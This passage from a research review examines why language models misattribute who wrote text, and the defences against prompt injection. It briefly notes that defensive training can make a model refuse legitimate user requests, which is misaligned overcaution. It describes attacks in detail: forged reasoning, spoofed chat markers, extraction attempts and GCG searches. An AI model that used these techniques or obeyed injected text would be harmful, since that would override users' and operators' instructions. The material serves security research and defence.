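In chat, the attack also worked on models from three other companies, with success rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2.

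Unlike the plain request, the paragraph also gave the models a reason to comply. They may have complied because of that argument rather than because they took the paragraph for their own reasoning. Two variations test this.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the justifications with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt or had a lucky coin. These succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. If the model had treated the paragraph as an outsider's claim, the absurd justifications should have worked much less often than the plausible ones.

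In the other, a language model rewrote each forged paragraph in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and it fell by a large amount on every model. The attack's success evidently depends much more on the style of the forged text than on its argument.

### Role probes

To separate failures of perception from failures of obedience, which success rates can't do, Ye and colleagues looked for the model's attribution in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of these numbers. For a token with hidden state $h$, the role probe gives role $r$ the probability

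$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\,w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}$$

where training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role. The researchers call the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability for the user role "Userness". The plainer terms "reasoning score" and "user score" will do here.

Real conversations would make poor training data for such a probe because the style of the text varies with its tag. Text inside user tags tends to be questions and requests, and text inside reasoning tags sounds like analysis. A probe could score almost perfectly by learning to recognise questions, and its score would not measure the effect of the tags.

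To prevent this, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put a copy of each inside the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. The copies differ only in their tags, so the probe has to learn how the tags change the hidden states of the words inside them. It never receives the hidden states of the tag tokens.

The researchers also had to control for position, because in many formats the assistant's answer follows a block of reasoning, and a probe could identify answers by how late they come. They put random text of varying length in that block and the same amount in front of the other copies. They accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and identified the roles in real conversations, which its training data did not include.

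### Style against tags

The first experiment used a conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The researchers ran it through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single user message. They then averaged the scores over each kind of text.

| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All text tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning: reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
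| User's messages: user score | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers: assistant score | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, the reasoning score was 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers, so the probe clearly separated the roles. The probe was trained to detect only tags, but removing them hardly changed its scores, so the style of the text seems to have the same internal effect as a tag. When the two conflicted in the last condition, style had a stronger effect than the tag. The model's reasoning had a user score of only 2% even though it was in a user message.

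A result from one conversation on one model could be due to chance, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 200 conversations from public collections on four open-weight models. Each model wrote its own assistant replies so that the test used that model's own style. For the user's messages, the relevant comparison is between user tags and tool tags, because a stranger's request in a web page arrives inside tool tags.

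| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user's messages still had user scores of 76% to 88% inside tool tags. These scores would be close to zero if tags determined the attribution. Text in the assistant's style was even less affected, with assistant scores of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. The tags do have some effect, since the tool score for the user's messages was at most 5.3% in user tags and rose on every model in tool tags.

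For the system role, position matters more than style, at least on gpt-oss-20b. The researchers removed the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a genuine system message 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell steadily after that. The genuine system message scored about 5%. The stranger can't place an email at the start of a conversation, so this gives them little help, but it shows that cues other than style can override a tag.

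### Predicting which attacks succeed

If role confusion explains these attacks, text that scores higher for the role it imitates should succeed more often. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged paragraphs had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, probably because the forgeries exaggerate the features of the style. Rewriting them lowered their reasoning score to 29%. Their user score was then 63%, and user is the correct role for text in a user message.

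The researchers pooled the 313 original forgeries with the 313 rewritten ones and sorted all 626 by reasoning score. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. This trend partly repeats the rewriting result, because a score that only distinguished the two styles would also predict success in a pool that is half one and half the other. A finer test, which changed one feature of the style at a time, gives better evidence:

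| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| Most characteristic two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five most characteristic phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into full ones | 42% | 26% |
| Complete rewrite | 20% | 10% |

The score and the success rate fall together, and sentence structure has the largest single effect. But the paper's figures for this model are not entirely consistent. Elsewhere it reports a success rate above 80% for unchanged forgeries on gpt-oss-20b, and a reasoning score of 29% after a complete rewrite.

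Features as small as a missing space can affect the reasoning score. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts immediately after a tag, so its first word has no space before it. The tokenizer has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. When the word is "The", the token without the space strongly raises the reasoning score, while the token with the space does not.

Users have no single style to imitate or remove, so the researchers tested ordinary injections by varying the text around a fixed command. They wrote 212 templates, of which 73 stated in plain words where the text came from, 42 used the chat formats of other models, 67 distorted such formats, and 30 gave no information about the role. They hid the command in web pages and made 1,000 attempts on an agent running gpt-oss-20b, measuring the user score only on the command's words.

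The same words received very different scores depending on the template. Templates that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. A plain statement that the user is speaking can therefore make the model treat a command more like the user's. But the five highest-scoring templates all looked like tags rather than sentences, which fits the finding by Edelman and colleagues that models use structure as well as content to identify the speaker.

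The user score also helps predict success after accounting for the role that a template names. In a regression that included both, each 10-percentage-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. At a given score, naming the user instead of the assistant multiplied the odds by 2.3.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a similar pattern on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They adapted the role probes to measure how strongly injected text registered as system text. For attacks that worked, the chance that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, where 0.5 would be guessing. For attacks that failed, it was 0.63 and 0.76. A measure of how far the model's attention moved away from the trusted instruction predicted successful attacks better than role confusion did, at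 0.95 and 0.89.

### Whether role confusion causes the failure

Owain Mogford, a professional tester of AI security, questioned whether the probe measures something the model acts on or something that merely accompanies the real cause. Mogford's comparison was that a thermometer predicts who is ill, but cooling it does not cure them. Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results on gpt-oss-20b, then tried to change the model's attribution without changing the text.

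The first method was steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Mogford steered along the probe's own direction for reasoning, using 16 harmful requests. When steering brought both kinds of text to a reasoning score of about 93%, the rewritten forgeries still succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 75% for the originals. The method was too weak to show whether the score or anything else caused the attacks to succeed, because even steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks barely changed the results.

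Mogford then replaced the hidden states of the forged text with those of its rewritten version. The success rate dropped from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. Neither intervention could test the role of the probe's direction, because the first was too weak and the second too crude.

Two other observations led Mogford to lean towards the thermometer interpretation. About 95% of the internal difference between original and rewritten forgeries lay outside the directions that the probe reads, and the score stopped predicting success among texts of the same style. The first is weak evidence, because rewriting a paragraph changes many things unrelated to roles. The second is more of a problem for the chat experiment, because it means that the trend across the 626 attempts comes largely from the contrast between two styles.

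Charles Ye replied that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement of the model's attribution and was never meant as a way to change it. Ye also conceded that rewriting "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously", so the chat experiment can't rule out other explanations. For example, the rewritten text might be less fluent to the model or less similar to the text on which it learned to comply.

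The causal argument therefore rests mainly on the agent experiment, where the command never changed. Ye argues that any other cause would have to vary with real tags when the text is the same, respond to false claims about the speaker, and affect whether the model complies. In Ye's view, anything that does all three is either the role itself or part of it.

This argument is good if templates affect the outcome only by changing the attribution. But they may also, for example, make the command stand out from the rest of the page or look like the start of a new task. The argument also leaves open what the probe measures. During training, a user tag indicates both that the user wrote the text and that the model should follow it, so the probe might respond more to the second than to the first. A model could correctly identify an email as tool output and still treat a sentence in it as an instruction.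 The user score would then be high even though the model had not mistaken where the sentence came from.

The probe also can't rule out that the model still represents the tag separately from style. Its scores for the roles always add up to 100%, and they depend only on the directions in the model's internal representations that best separated tags around neutral web text. A strong effect of style along those directions can hide the tag's effect, even if other directions still carry information about the tag. The results support the claim that style and tags shift the representations in the same directions, and that style usually shifts them further. This is narrower than Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the security boundary "does not exist in latent space", meaning in those representations.

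### Larger and newer models

The four models in the probe experiments have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Size made little difference within that range. The user score inside tool tags was 88% on gpt-oss-20b and 85% on gpt-oss-120b, a model about six times as large. Outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed models, so they can study only those models' behaviour.

More capable models may sometimes be easier to fool. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested forged reasoning in an agent's stored memory, reworded to get past a defence. The attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on two GPT models and 44% of the time on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. With only three models from two companies, differences in training rather than capability might explain the gap. Edelman and colleagues' forged conversations also worked on models as strong as Claude Opus 5, though those attacks imitated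 structure as well as style.

The probes may not work equally well on every model. Ye and colleagues found that every model they tried clearly separated user text from assistant text in its hidden states, but fewer clearly separated reasoning. The striking results for forged reasoning come from gpt-oss-20b, which separates all its roles unusually well.

Forged reasoning has become much less effective. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models mostly resisted it. OpenAI likewise measured a rise in resistance to imitated reasoning between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6.

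### Recognising attacks instead of sources

A model can resist the line about the bank account by recognising that the text came from a tool and therefore has no authority, whatever the wording, or by recognising the wording as typical of an attack. Ye and colleagues call the second method "attack memorisation" and argue that current defences depend on it. Their evidence is that models with nearly perfect scores on fixed benchmarks still fail against people who keep rephrasing their attacks, and that role probes show that style overrides tags.

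Memorisation also causes problems when the model can't tell sources apart. A model that learns to distrust suspicious reasoning has to apply the same distrust to its own. It then no longer acts reliably on its conclusions, and its written reasoning predicts its behaviour less well. Likewise, a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse its user. Ye and colleagues believe that newer models resist forged reasoning in this way, by detecting that a passage doesn't read like their own reasoning. The models would still be judging by style, so a better imitation could defeat this defence.

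This explanation of the newer models is plausible but untested, because nobody outside the companies can run role probes on them. It also doesn't seem to explain all defensive training. StruQ's training injections were ordinary requests, so its models could not succeed just by recognising suspicious wording. They had to use something about where an instruction appeared, though not necessarily the tag. The Llama model trained with SecAlign, for example, learned to ignore whichever instruction came last.

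## Which cues models use to decide who said what

The Llama model trained with SecAlign had learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reason. Training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so a model can learn a shortcut even when a simple correct rule is available. This can easily happen when a model learns to identify who wrote a piece of text. The correct rule is to check the last real message-opening token before the text, but in ordinary conversations many other cues give the same answer. Users mostly write short requests and tools mostly return structured data, so a model could attribute nearly every message correctly without using the tags.

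### Three rules that agree on ordinary conversations

Edelman and colleagues describe three rules that a model might learn for deciding whether the user or a tool sent a message:

- **Content:** judge by the style and meaning of the text.
- **Any marker:** find the latest role name that follows a message-opening marker, whether that marker is a real control token or an imitation.
- **Real control tokens only:** do the same, but ignore imitations.

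Their two-layer transformer, which showed how little machinery the correct rule needs, can follow any of the three. To judge content, its first attention head gives each token $x$ the score

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

where $D_u(x)$ and $D_t(x)$ are the token's frequencies in user messages and tool results. A word that is twice as common in user messages scores about 0.69, and one that is twice as common in tool results scores about −0.69. At each position $j$, the head stores $C_j$, an average of the scores of nearby tokens. The second head gives each position an attention weight $\alpha_j$ and computes

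$$z = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\big[(1-w)\,C_j + w\,r_j\big]$$

Here $r_j$ is 1 for the word "user", −1 for "tool" and 0 for anything else. A positive $z$ means the user sent the message, and a negative $z$ means a tool did. With $w = 0$, the head reads the content average stored just after the message. With $w = 1$, it reads the latest role name after a marker. The weight $\eta$ it gives imitations determines whether forged markers count. Values of $w$ between 0 and 1 mix content and structure.

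The table shows how each rule performs against three attacks from inside a message. When the attacker only forges markers, the text after the false boundary still reads like a tool result.

| Rule | No attack | Misleading content | Forged markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Any marker | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Real control tokens only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

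A user's text can happen to resemble tool output, so the results for the content rule hold only with high probability, unlike those for the two marker rules.

Ordinary conversations can't teach a model which rule to use, since all three give the right answer. Adding examples of misleading content would penalise the content rule, but it can't teach the model to prefer the safe marker rule to the unsafe one unless those examples also contain forged markers.

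### Asking models who sent a message

Edelman and colleagues built a test called "Who Said What" to find out which cues real models use. They put a conversation in the model's context, picked a few words that occurred in it only once, and asked the model whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They read the model's answer from its scores for "Yes" and "No".

One version tested misleading content by merging several consecutive messages from real agent conversations into one, so text from one role appeared inside another role's message with no markers around it. The other version tested forged structure by filling every message with random web text, so the wording gave no clue to the sender, and adding look-alike markers. The researchers tried several marker styles on each model and kept the most effective one.

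Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than forged structure did, but Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about misleading content and failed on forged structure. Edelman and colleagues conclude that models rely on different mixtures of content and structure, and rarely on real control tokens alone. An attack that combines both cues, like their forged conversations in tool output, therefore has a good chance of fooling either kind of model.

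The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't support a precise ranking of models. They also don't show that a model uses the same mixture of cues in other situations.

### Fixing one weakness and exposing another

Edelman and colleagues next trained small two-layer transformers on artificial conversations made of random tokens. The tokens in user messages came from a different distribution than those in tool results. The model's replies also used one distribution after a user message and another after a tool result, so the researchers could tell from its predictions which role it had attributed to the message.

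The training had three stages, modelled on those of a real assistant. In the first stage, 90% of the conversations had no separators, and 10% had role names and separators made of ordinary tokens. In the second, real control tokens marked every message. In the third, half of the conversations contained misleading content, such as user-style text in a tool result. The model learned to reply according to the true role.

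After the second stage, the models handled clean conversations and forged markers almost perfectly, but misleading content fooled them. The third stage made them resistant to misleading content but vulnerable to forged markers. The combined attack worked after both stages, only slightly less often after the third. Averaged over 64 training runs, the models' attention shifted accordingly, from nearby content to the latest role name at the start of a message, whether the marker before it was real or forged.

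The argument about the three rules predicts this result. The ordinary tokens that served as forged markers had marked genuine boundaries in the first stage, and the later stages didn't train the models to stop relying on them. A toy model can't show how often this happens in real ones, but it may explain why companies' newer models resist many plain injections and still follow instructions in forged conversations.

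The researchers then ran a similar experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, using the attribution question. They fine-tuned one copy on three attacks with misleading content and another on four attacks with forged markers. The table gives the share of correct answers on attacks that neither copy was trained on.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
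| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in six other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy was fully protected against new attacks of the type it had trained on, but the protection barely transferred to the other type. The copy trained on misleading content behaved much as the any-marker rule predicts. It did somewhat better on formats other than Qwen's own, perhaps because a Qwen model is less likely to process those markers as a boundary.

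The copy trained on forged markers handled even formats it had never seen, which makes it look more secure, but it failed on all the misleading content. A model that relied only on real control tokens would have resisted both. The copy may have learned another shortcut, treating a forged marker as a sign of a tool result.

### Shortcuts based on task and position

A model can also learn shortcuts unrelated to style or markers. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's 2024 hierarchy training. They then gave it a system message telling it to refuse certain requests, followed by a user message making one. They also added a line telling the model to ignore the restriction, either in the user's message, where the line had no authority, or in the system message, where it did.

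The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the line came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system message. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. The training therefore made the model less sensitive to the source of the line, probably by teaching it to refuse whenever such a line appeared.

For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising attacks. Each system message set a task, and the model could read the user's text either as material for that task or as a separate request. For example, the task might be to classify a question by whether it calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's text might be "What if humans could live forever?" The correct output is "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question.

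The researchers then tested the model as a password checker. Its resistance to one set of attempts to extract the system message rose from 10% to 90%. But when a user asked it to check the grammar of "Access Granted" and print the sentence if it was correct, the model printed it. The system messages used in training had included similar tasks, so the model seemed to treat such tasks as instructions wherever they appeared. Its outputs also stayed largely the same when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages.

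Adding swapped examples to the training data made the model more resistant to attacks from an online game in which players try to steal or bypass passwords. Resistance to extraction rose from 33% to 96%, and resistance to bypassing rose from 33% to 72%. But the improved model used another shortcut. Its accuracy on one test fell from 100% to below 50% when a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before the main instruction. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after it.

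Wang and colleagues traced this failure to distance from the beginning of the text. Inserting blank tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position. The model had learned to treat the earliest text as the instruction and everything after it as roughly equal. Ye and colleagues found a similar dependence on position when they probed how gpt-oss-20b represents system text.

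Models can prefer position to markers that always give the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a model learns to recognise the beginning of a text from the enormous amount of data in pretraining, while far less of that data contains chat markers. Giving the markers' vectors extra training made little difference. Resistance to extraction in the game attacks rose from 33% to 35%, and resistance to bypassing fell from 33% to 32%.

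### How much a genuine tag weighs

Other researchers put two conflicting instructions under genuine tags and record which one the model follows. This measures obedience as well as the model's perception of who said what, but it gives some idea of how much a tag alone affects the model.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on conflicting instructions, such as a request for English in the system message and a request for French from the user. The models followed each instruction 75% to 91% of the time when it was the only one. When the two conflicted, they followed the system message only 10% to 46% of the time on average.

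For three of the models, the researchers also put both rules in one user message and attributed them to people or publications of different standing. The table shows how often the models followed the rule from the source of higher standing, counting only replies that followed exactly one rule.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | Scientific journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
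| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social rank, which models learn from ordinary text, influences them more than system and user tags do. The figures support a weaker claim. Each rule had the higher rank equally often, so a label with no influence would score about 50%. Only the appeal to a majority scored clearly above that on all three models. The model that scored 14.4% for the system message strongly preferred the user's message, so it was not ignoring the difference between the two. That preference could come from the user tag, the order of the messages, or the fact that the user's message also contained the task.

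To separate such causes, Laddha and colleagues wrote 1,080 scenarios with up to five conflicting instructions. They kept the wording fixed, changed only how each instruction reached the model, and scored about 1.9 million replies.

Order and message boundaries had large effects. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first one won 72% to 95% of the time. When the same lines were in separate messages, the first won only 23% to 63% of the time, although both messages had the user role.

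The effect of the system tag depended on the model family. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time and Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. For gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, where OpenAI's format uses the developer role for such policies, the rates were 63% and 76%. These figures exclude replies that followed none of the instructions. Including those replies lowers the gpt-oss rates to 35% and 51%. When the policy came last, the gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time with the real developer tag and 54% to 63% of the time when it was labelled text in a user message. OpenAI trained these models in the instruction hierarchy, so a real tag can have a large effect on a model trained to use it, though the families also differ in other ways.

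In tool and file tasks where the policy came first, the real tag did 6 to 49 percentage points worse than the written label. The cause may be the policy's closeness to the tool descriptions rather than the tag itself, because all three families' templates put those descriptions in the system or developer message. Formatting tasks, which had no such tools, did not show the drop.

For the stranger's email, the most important conflict is between the user's instructions and those in a tool result. In such conflicts, gpt-oss-20b followed the user 77% of the time, while Qwen3-14B with reasoning turned off did so only 53% of the time. The instruction in the tool result was not disguised as the user's. However, it was harmless and came from a tool that reads configuration settings, so following it might have seemed reasonable.

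Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight models two conflicting instructions, with either the first in the system message or both in one user message, and measured how often the models followed the first. Putting it in the system message raised that rate by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and 20 for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers call Llama "anti-hierarchy", but it may be reacting to the instructions being in separate messages and not to the system tag. In Laddha and colleagues' test, splitting two instructions between messages made models follow the first one 20 to 61 points less often even when both had the user role, although that test did not include Llama.

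Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained a linear probe on Llama's hidden states. It predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction based only on the type of conflict and the phrasing. The model thus represents which instruction it will follow before it writes anything. The probe doesn't show whether Llama had recognised the system message as such, because it was trained on which instruction the model followed, not on where each instruction came from.

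Averaging four probes, each trained on one conflict, gave a direction that raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts when added to the hidden states. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience only to 16%. A probe can therefore be accurate and still give a poor direction for steering. This weakens Mogford's argument against role probes, which was based on steering along one.

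Written source labels and differences in language have smaller effects. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the stated authority of a claim's source in 450 agent tasks. This changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases with competing evidence and 1.7% of cases with supporting evidence. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models obeyed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3 percentage points. The change of language may act as an extra sign that a new message has begun.

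Moving untrusted text into a tool message to lower its authority didn't reliably help in a small test with seven models acting as graders. On grade-school maths, attackers usually found it easier to get a worthless answer marked as correct when the answer arrived as a tool result. Results on two other grading tasks were mixed. One possible reason is that tools are usually a good source of facts in training, so a tool tag might make a model more likely to accept the text's claims even if it also makes the model less likely to follow its instructions.

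### Style, marker text or control token

The main studies appear to disagree about which cue matters most. Ye and colleagues emphasise style, Deng and colleagues the text of the markers, and Zhan and colleagues the control token's learned vector. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies varied different things.

Ye and colleagues compared the effect of style with that of genuine tags placed by the software, but their attacker never had a real control token. Zhan and colleagues changed only the tokens and kept the style and wording identical, so their experiment could not detect an effect of style. Both can be right, since the style of a passage may outweigh the genuine tag around it even if an attack becomes much stronger when the attacker inserts a real control token just before the passage. Deng and colleagues' conclusion holds only in part, and only for Qwen3-8B.

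No single cue dominates in every model. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted misleading content almost completely, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models use style to decide who said what. GPT-5.4's behavior fits that claim better. Models probably combine several cues, with weights that vary by model and situation.

Broader adversarial training might still teach models the correct rule. Each of the two copies of Qwen3.5-27B generalised perfectly to new attacks of the type it had trained on, so a single model trained on both types might resist both. Edelman and colleagues did not report that experiment, but they accept that future models may entirely solve the kind of spoofing they studied. Guo and colleagues' adversarial training also improved robustness on tests unlike the training tasks.

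Resistance to every known attack would not show that a model had learned the correct rule. The Qwen copy trained on forged markers scored 100% on them without learning the rule. Wang and colleagues removed the task shortcut and then found the position shortcut. They expect this "find-and-fix" process to keep revealing more shortcuts.

Developers could make shortcuts less useful by varying each cue in the training data independently of the true role. The data would need to include genuine user messages that look like tool output or contain typed markers, and tool results that look like user messages. If every other cue were unreliable, only the real control tokens would predict the role. But developers can vary only the cues they have thought of or that an automated attacker has found.

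Comparing real and split markers tests more directly what a model has learned. Zhan and colleagues suggest applying this test to models defended with StruQ and SecAlign. A model that followed the correct rule would treat text after a forged marker as the user's if the marker was a real control token, and as the tool's if it was split into word pieces. A large identity gap is therefore partly a good sign, because it means the model distinguishes real control tokens from imitations.

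## Trust labels attached to every token

A model may rely on the wrong cues partly because the correct one appears so rarely. A chat template puts a few control tokens in front of each message, and the thousands of tokens that follow carry no sign of their source. Several research groups have therefore changed the model's input so that the software gives every token a source label, or provenance label, separate from the text.

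### A second list of numbers

An ordinary model receives one list of token numbers. A model with provenance labels also receives a second list of the same length, which gives the source of each token. In the email example, the application passes the system message, the user's request and the stranger's email as separate pieces. The software tokenizes each piece and labels every token with a number for its source, such as 0 for the system, 1 for the user and 2 for outside data. A token's label depends only on which piece it came from, so every token of the email is labeled 2, whatever the stranger writes.

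This should hold even if the tokenizer turns a typed marker into a real control token, because that token would also have label 2. But the software must assign the labels before it joins the messages. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, suggest that chat templates make it easy to extract the labels. If the software extracted them by reading the markers in the finished sequence, a forged control token could change the label of everything after it.

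### Labels in the input vector

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, adapted an idea from BERT, an older language model that received a label for each of two text segments. Their design has one learned vector for each of four sources: system, user, data and the model's own output. If token $t_i$ has the label $h_i$, the first layer receives

$$x_i = E_{\text{tok}}[t_i] + E_{\text{seg}}[h_i]$$

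where $E_{\text{tok}}$ holds the ordinary token vectors and $E_{\text{seg}}$ the four new ones. The word "transfer" therefore enters the model as one vector when the user writes it and as another when it appears in the email.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on examples that contained no attacks. Four kinds of hand-written injection succeeded 49.4% of the time on average when only control tokens separated instructions from data, and 33.7% when the model also had segment embeddings. With injections in the training data, both versions resisted almost all similar attacks. On a harder set, with injected text at both ends of the data, the embeddings lowered the average success rate from 17.1% to 9.7%. The embeddings helped little when plain-text separators replaced the control tokens. In a larger set of attacks on models trained without injections, adding them to that format left the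 average success rate at about 75%.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead of adding something to them. Their method takes the numbers in each vector in pairs and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

Instruction tokens keep their original vectors. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters. It also preserves the angles between the vectors of data tokens, so words with similar vectors remain similar after rotation. A 90-degree rotation separated instructions from data best among the eight rotation angles the researchers tried on Qwen3-8B.

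They fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions, again without attacks. The table gives average success rates for injections in the data.

| Injections | Control tokens and a written explanation | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, ordinary text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, program code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's attacks at the end of the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ's attacks at both ends | 45% | 36% |

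These averages combine very different results from different models. The success rate of StruQ's attacks at the end of the data fell from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral 7B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama 2 7B. Zverev and colleagues also tested segment embeddings, which brought almost no improvement on average. This conflicts with the earlier results, so the benefit of segment embeddings probably depends on the model and the training.

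Wang and colleagues use the position numbers that every model already receives. They leave a gap of size $d$ between the system message and the user's message:

$$p'_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{for system tokens} \\ p_i + d & \text{for user tokens} \end{cases}$$

With a gap of 100, a user's message that would have started at position 9 starts at position 109. The order of tokens within each message stays the same. The researchers had found that models used task type and position as shortcuts, and suspected that this was because the format signaled the role too weakly. They added the gap in response. They report that models trained with it separate roles substantially better and depend less on those shortcuts. However, they developed the method for only two roles, and an agent has to distinguish more.

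### Whether later layers still have the label

Each layer of a model changes the vectors it receives, so a label added at the input may become hard to recover. Zverev and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by training a linear probe at each layer to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. In half of their test prompts, the data was itself an instruction taken from another example, so wording alone didn't reliably distinguish the two. With either segment embeddings or ASIDE, the probe was 100% accurate at the input. With segment embeddings, its accuracy in later layers dropped to about that of a model without labels, while ASIDE kept the highest accuracy throughout.

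A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers gave injected text the unrotated vectors that normally belong to instructions. The injections then succeeded almost twice as often. Wu and colleagues similarly gave data the user's segment vector, and the success rate of a plain injection on their most robust model rose from 13.0% to 23.1%. That model used the label, but it still resisted most injections that carried the wrong label, so it must also have relied on other cues.

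If the signal fades, the software can supply it again. In augmented intermediate representations, a design by Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, every layer has its own small table of label vectors. If $x_{ij}$ is the vector for token $i$ on entering layer $j$, and $k_i$ is the token's label, the layer works with

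$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

where $S_j$ is that layer's table. For a model with 8 billion parameters and three labels, this adds about 0.4 million parameters.

They compared this design with control tokens and with segment embeddings, using the same training examples for all three. They trained some models on correct answers alone, as in StruQ, and others on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as in SecAlign. No type of hand-written attack succeeded more than 1% of the time against any of the three designs.

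The differences appeared only under a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights. The researchers used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search for text that makes the attacker's chosen output more probable. They measured success by the model's probability of producing the phrase "hacked!".

| Model | Training | Control tokens | Segment embeddings | Label at every layer |
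|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Correct answers | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Preference pairs | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Preference pairs | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference pairs | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Repeating the label gave the best result in all six comparisons. Segment embeddings did worse than control tokens on the smallest model but better on the other two. The searches ran for only 50 steps against models trained on correct answers and 200 against those trained on preference pairs. They were more effective the longer they ran, so an attacker who ran more steps might do better. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that their design offers no formal guarantee and that they tested only single exchanges, not agents.

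### Reducing attention to untrusted text

In all of these designs, the model has to learn what to do about the label. Provenance-Aware Transformers also use the label to limit how much the model reads from untrusted text. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, borrow the idea from operating systems, where the source of an operation determines what it may do. They assign each token to one of four "rings":

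- **Ring 0:** the operator's instructions.
- **Ring 1:** text that the assistant has already written.
- **Ring 2:** the user's messages and other permitted content.
- **Ring 3:** untrusted text from outside.

The first part of the design resembles segment embeddings. For token $t_i$ in ring $r_i$, the model receives

$$x_i = E_{\text{tok}}[t_i] + \alpha\, E_{\text{org}}[r_i]$$

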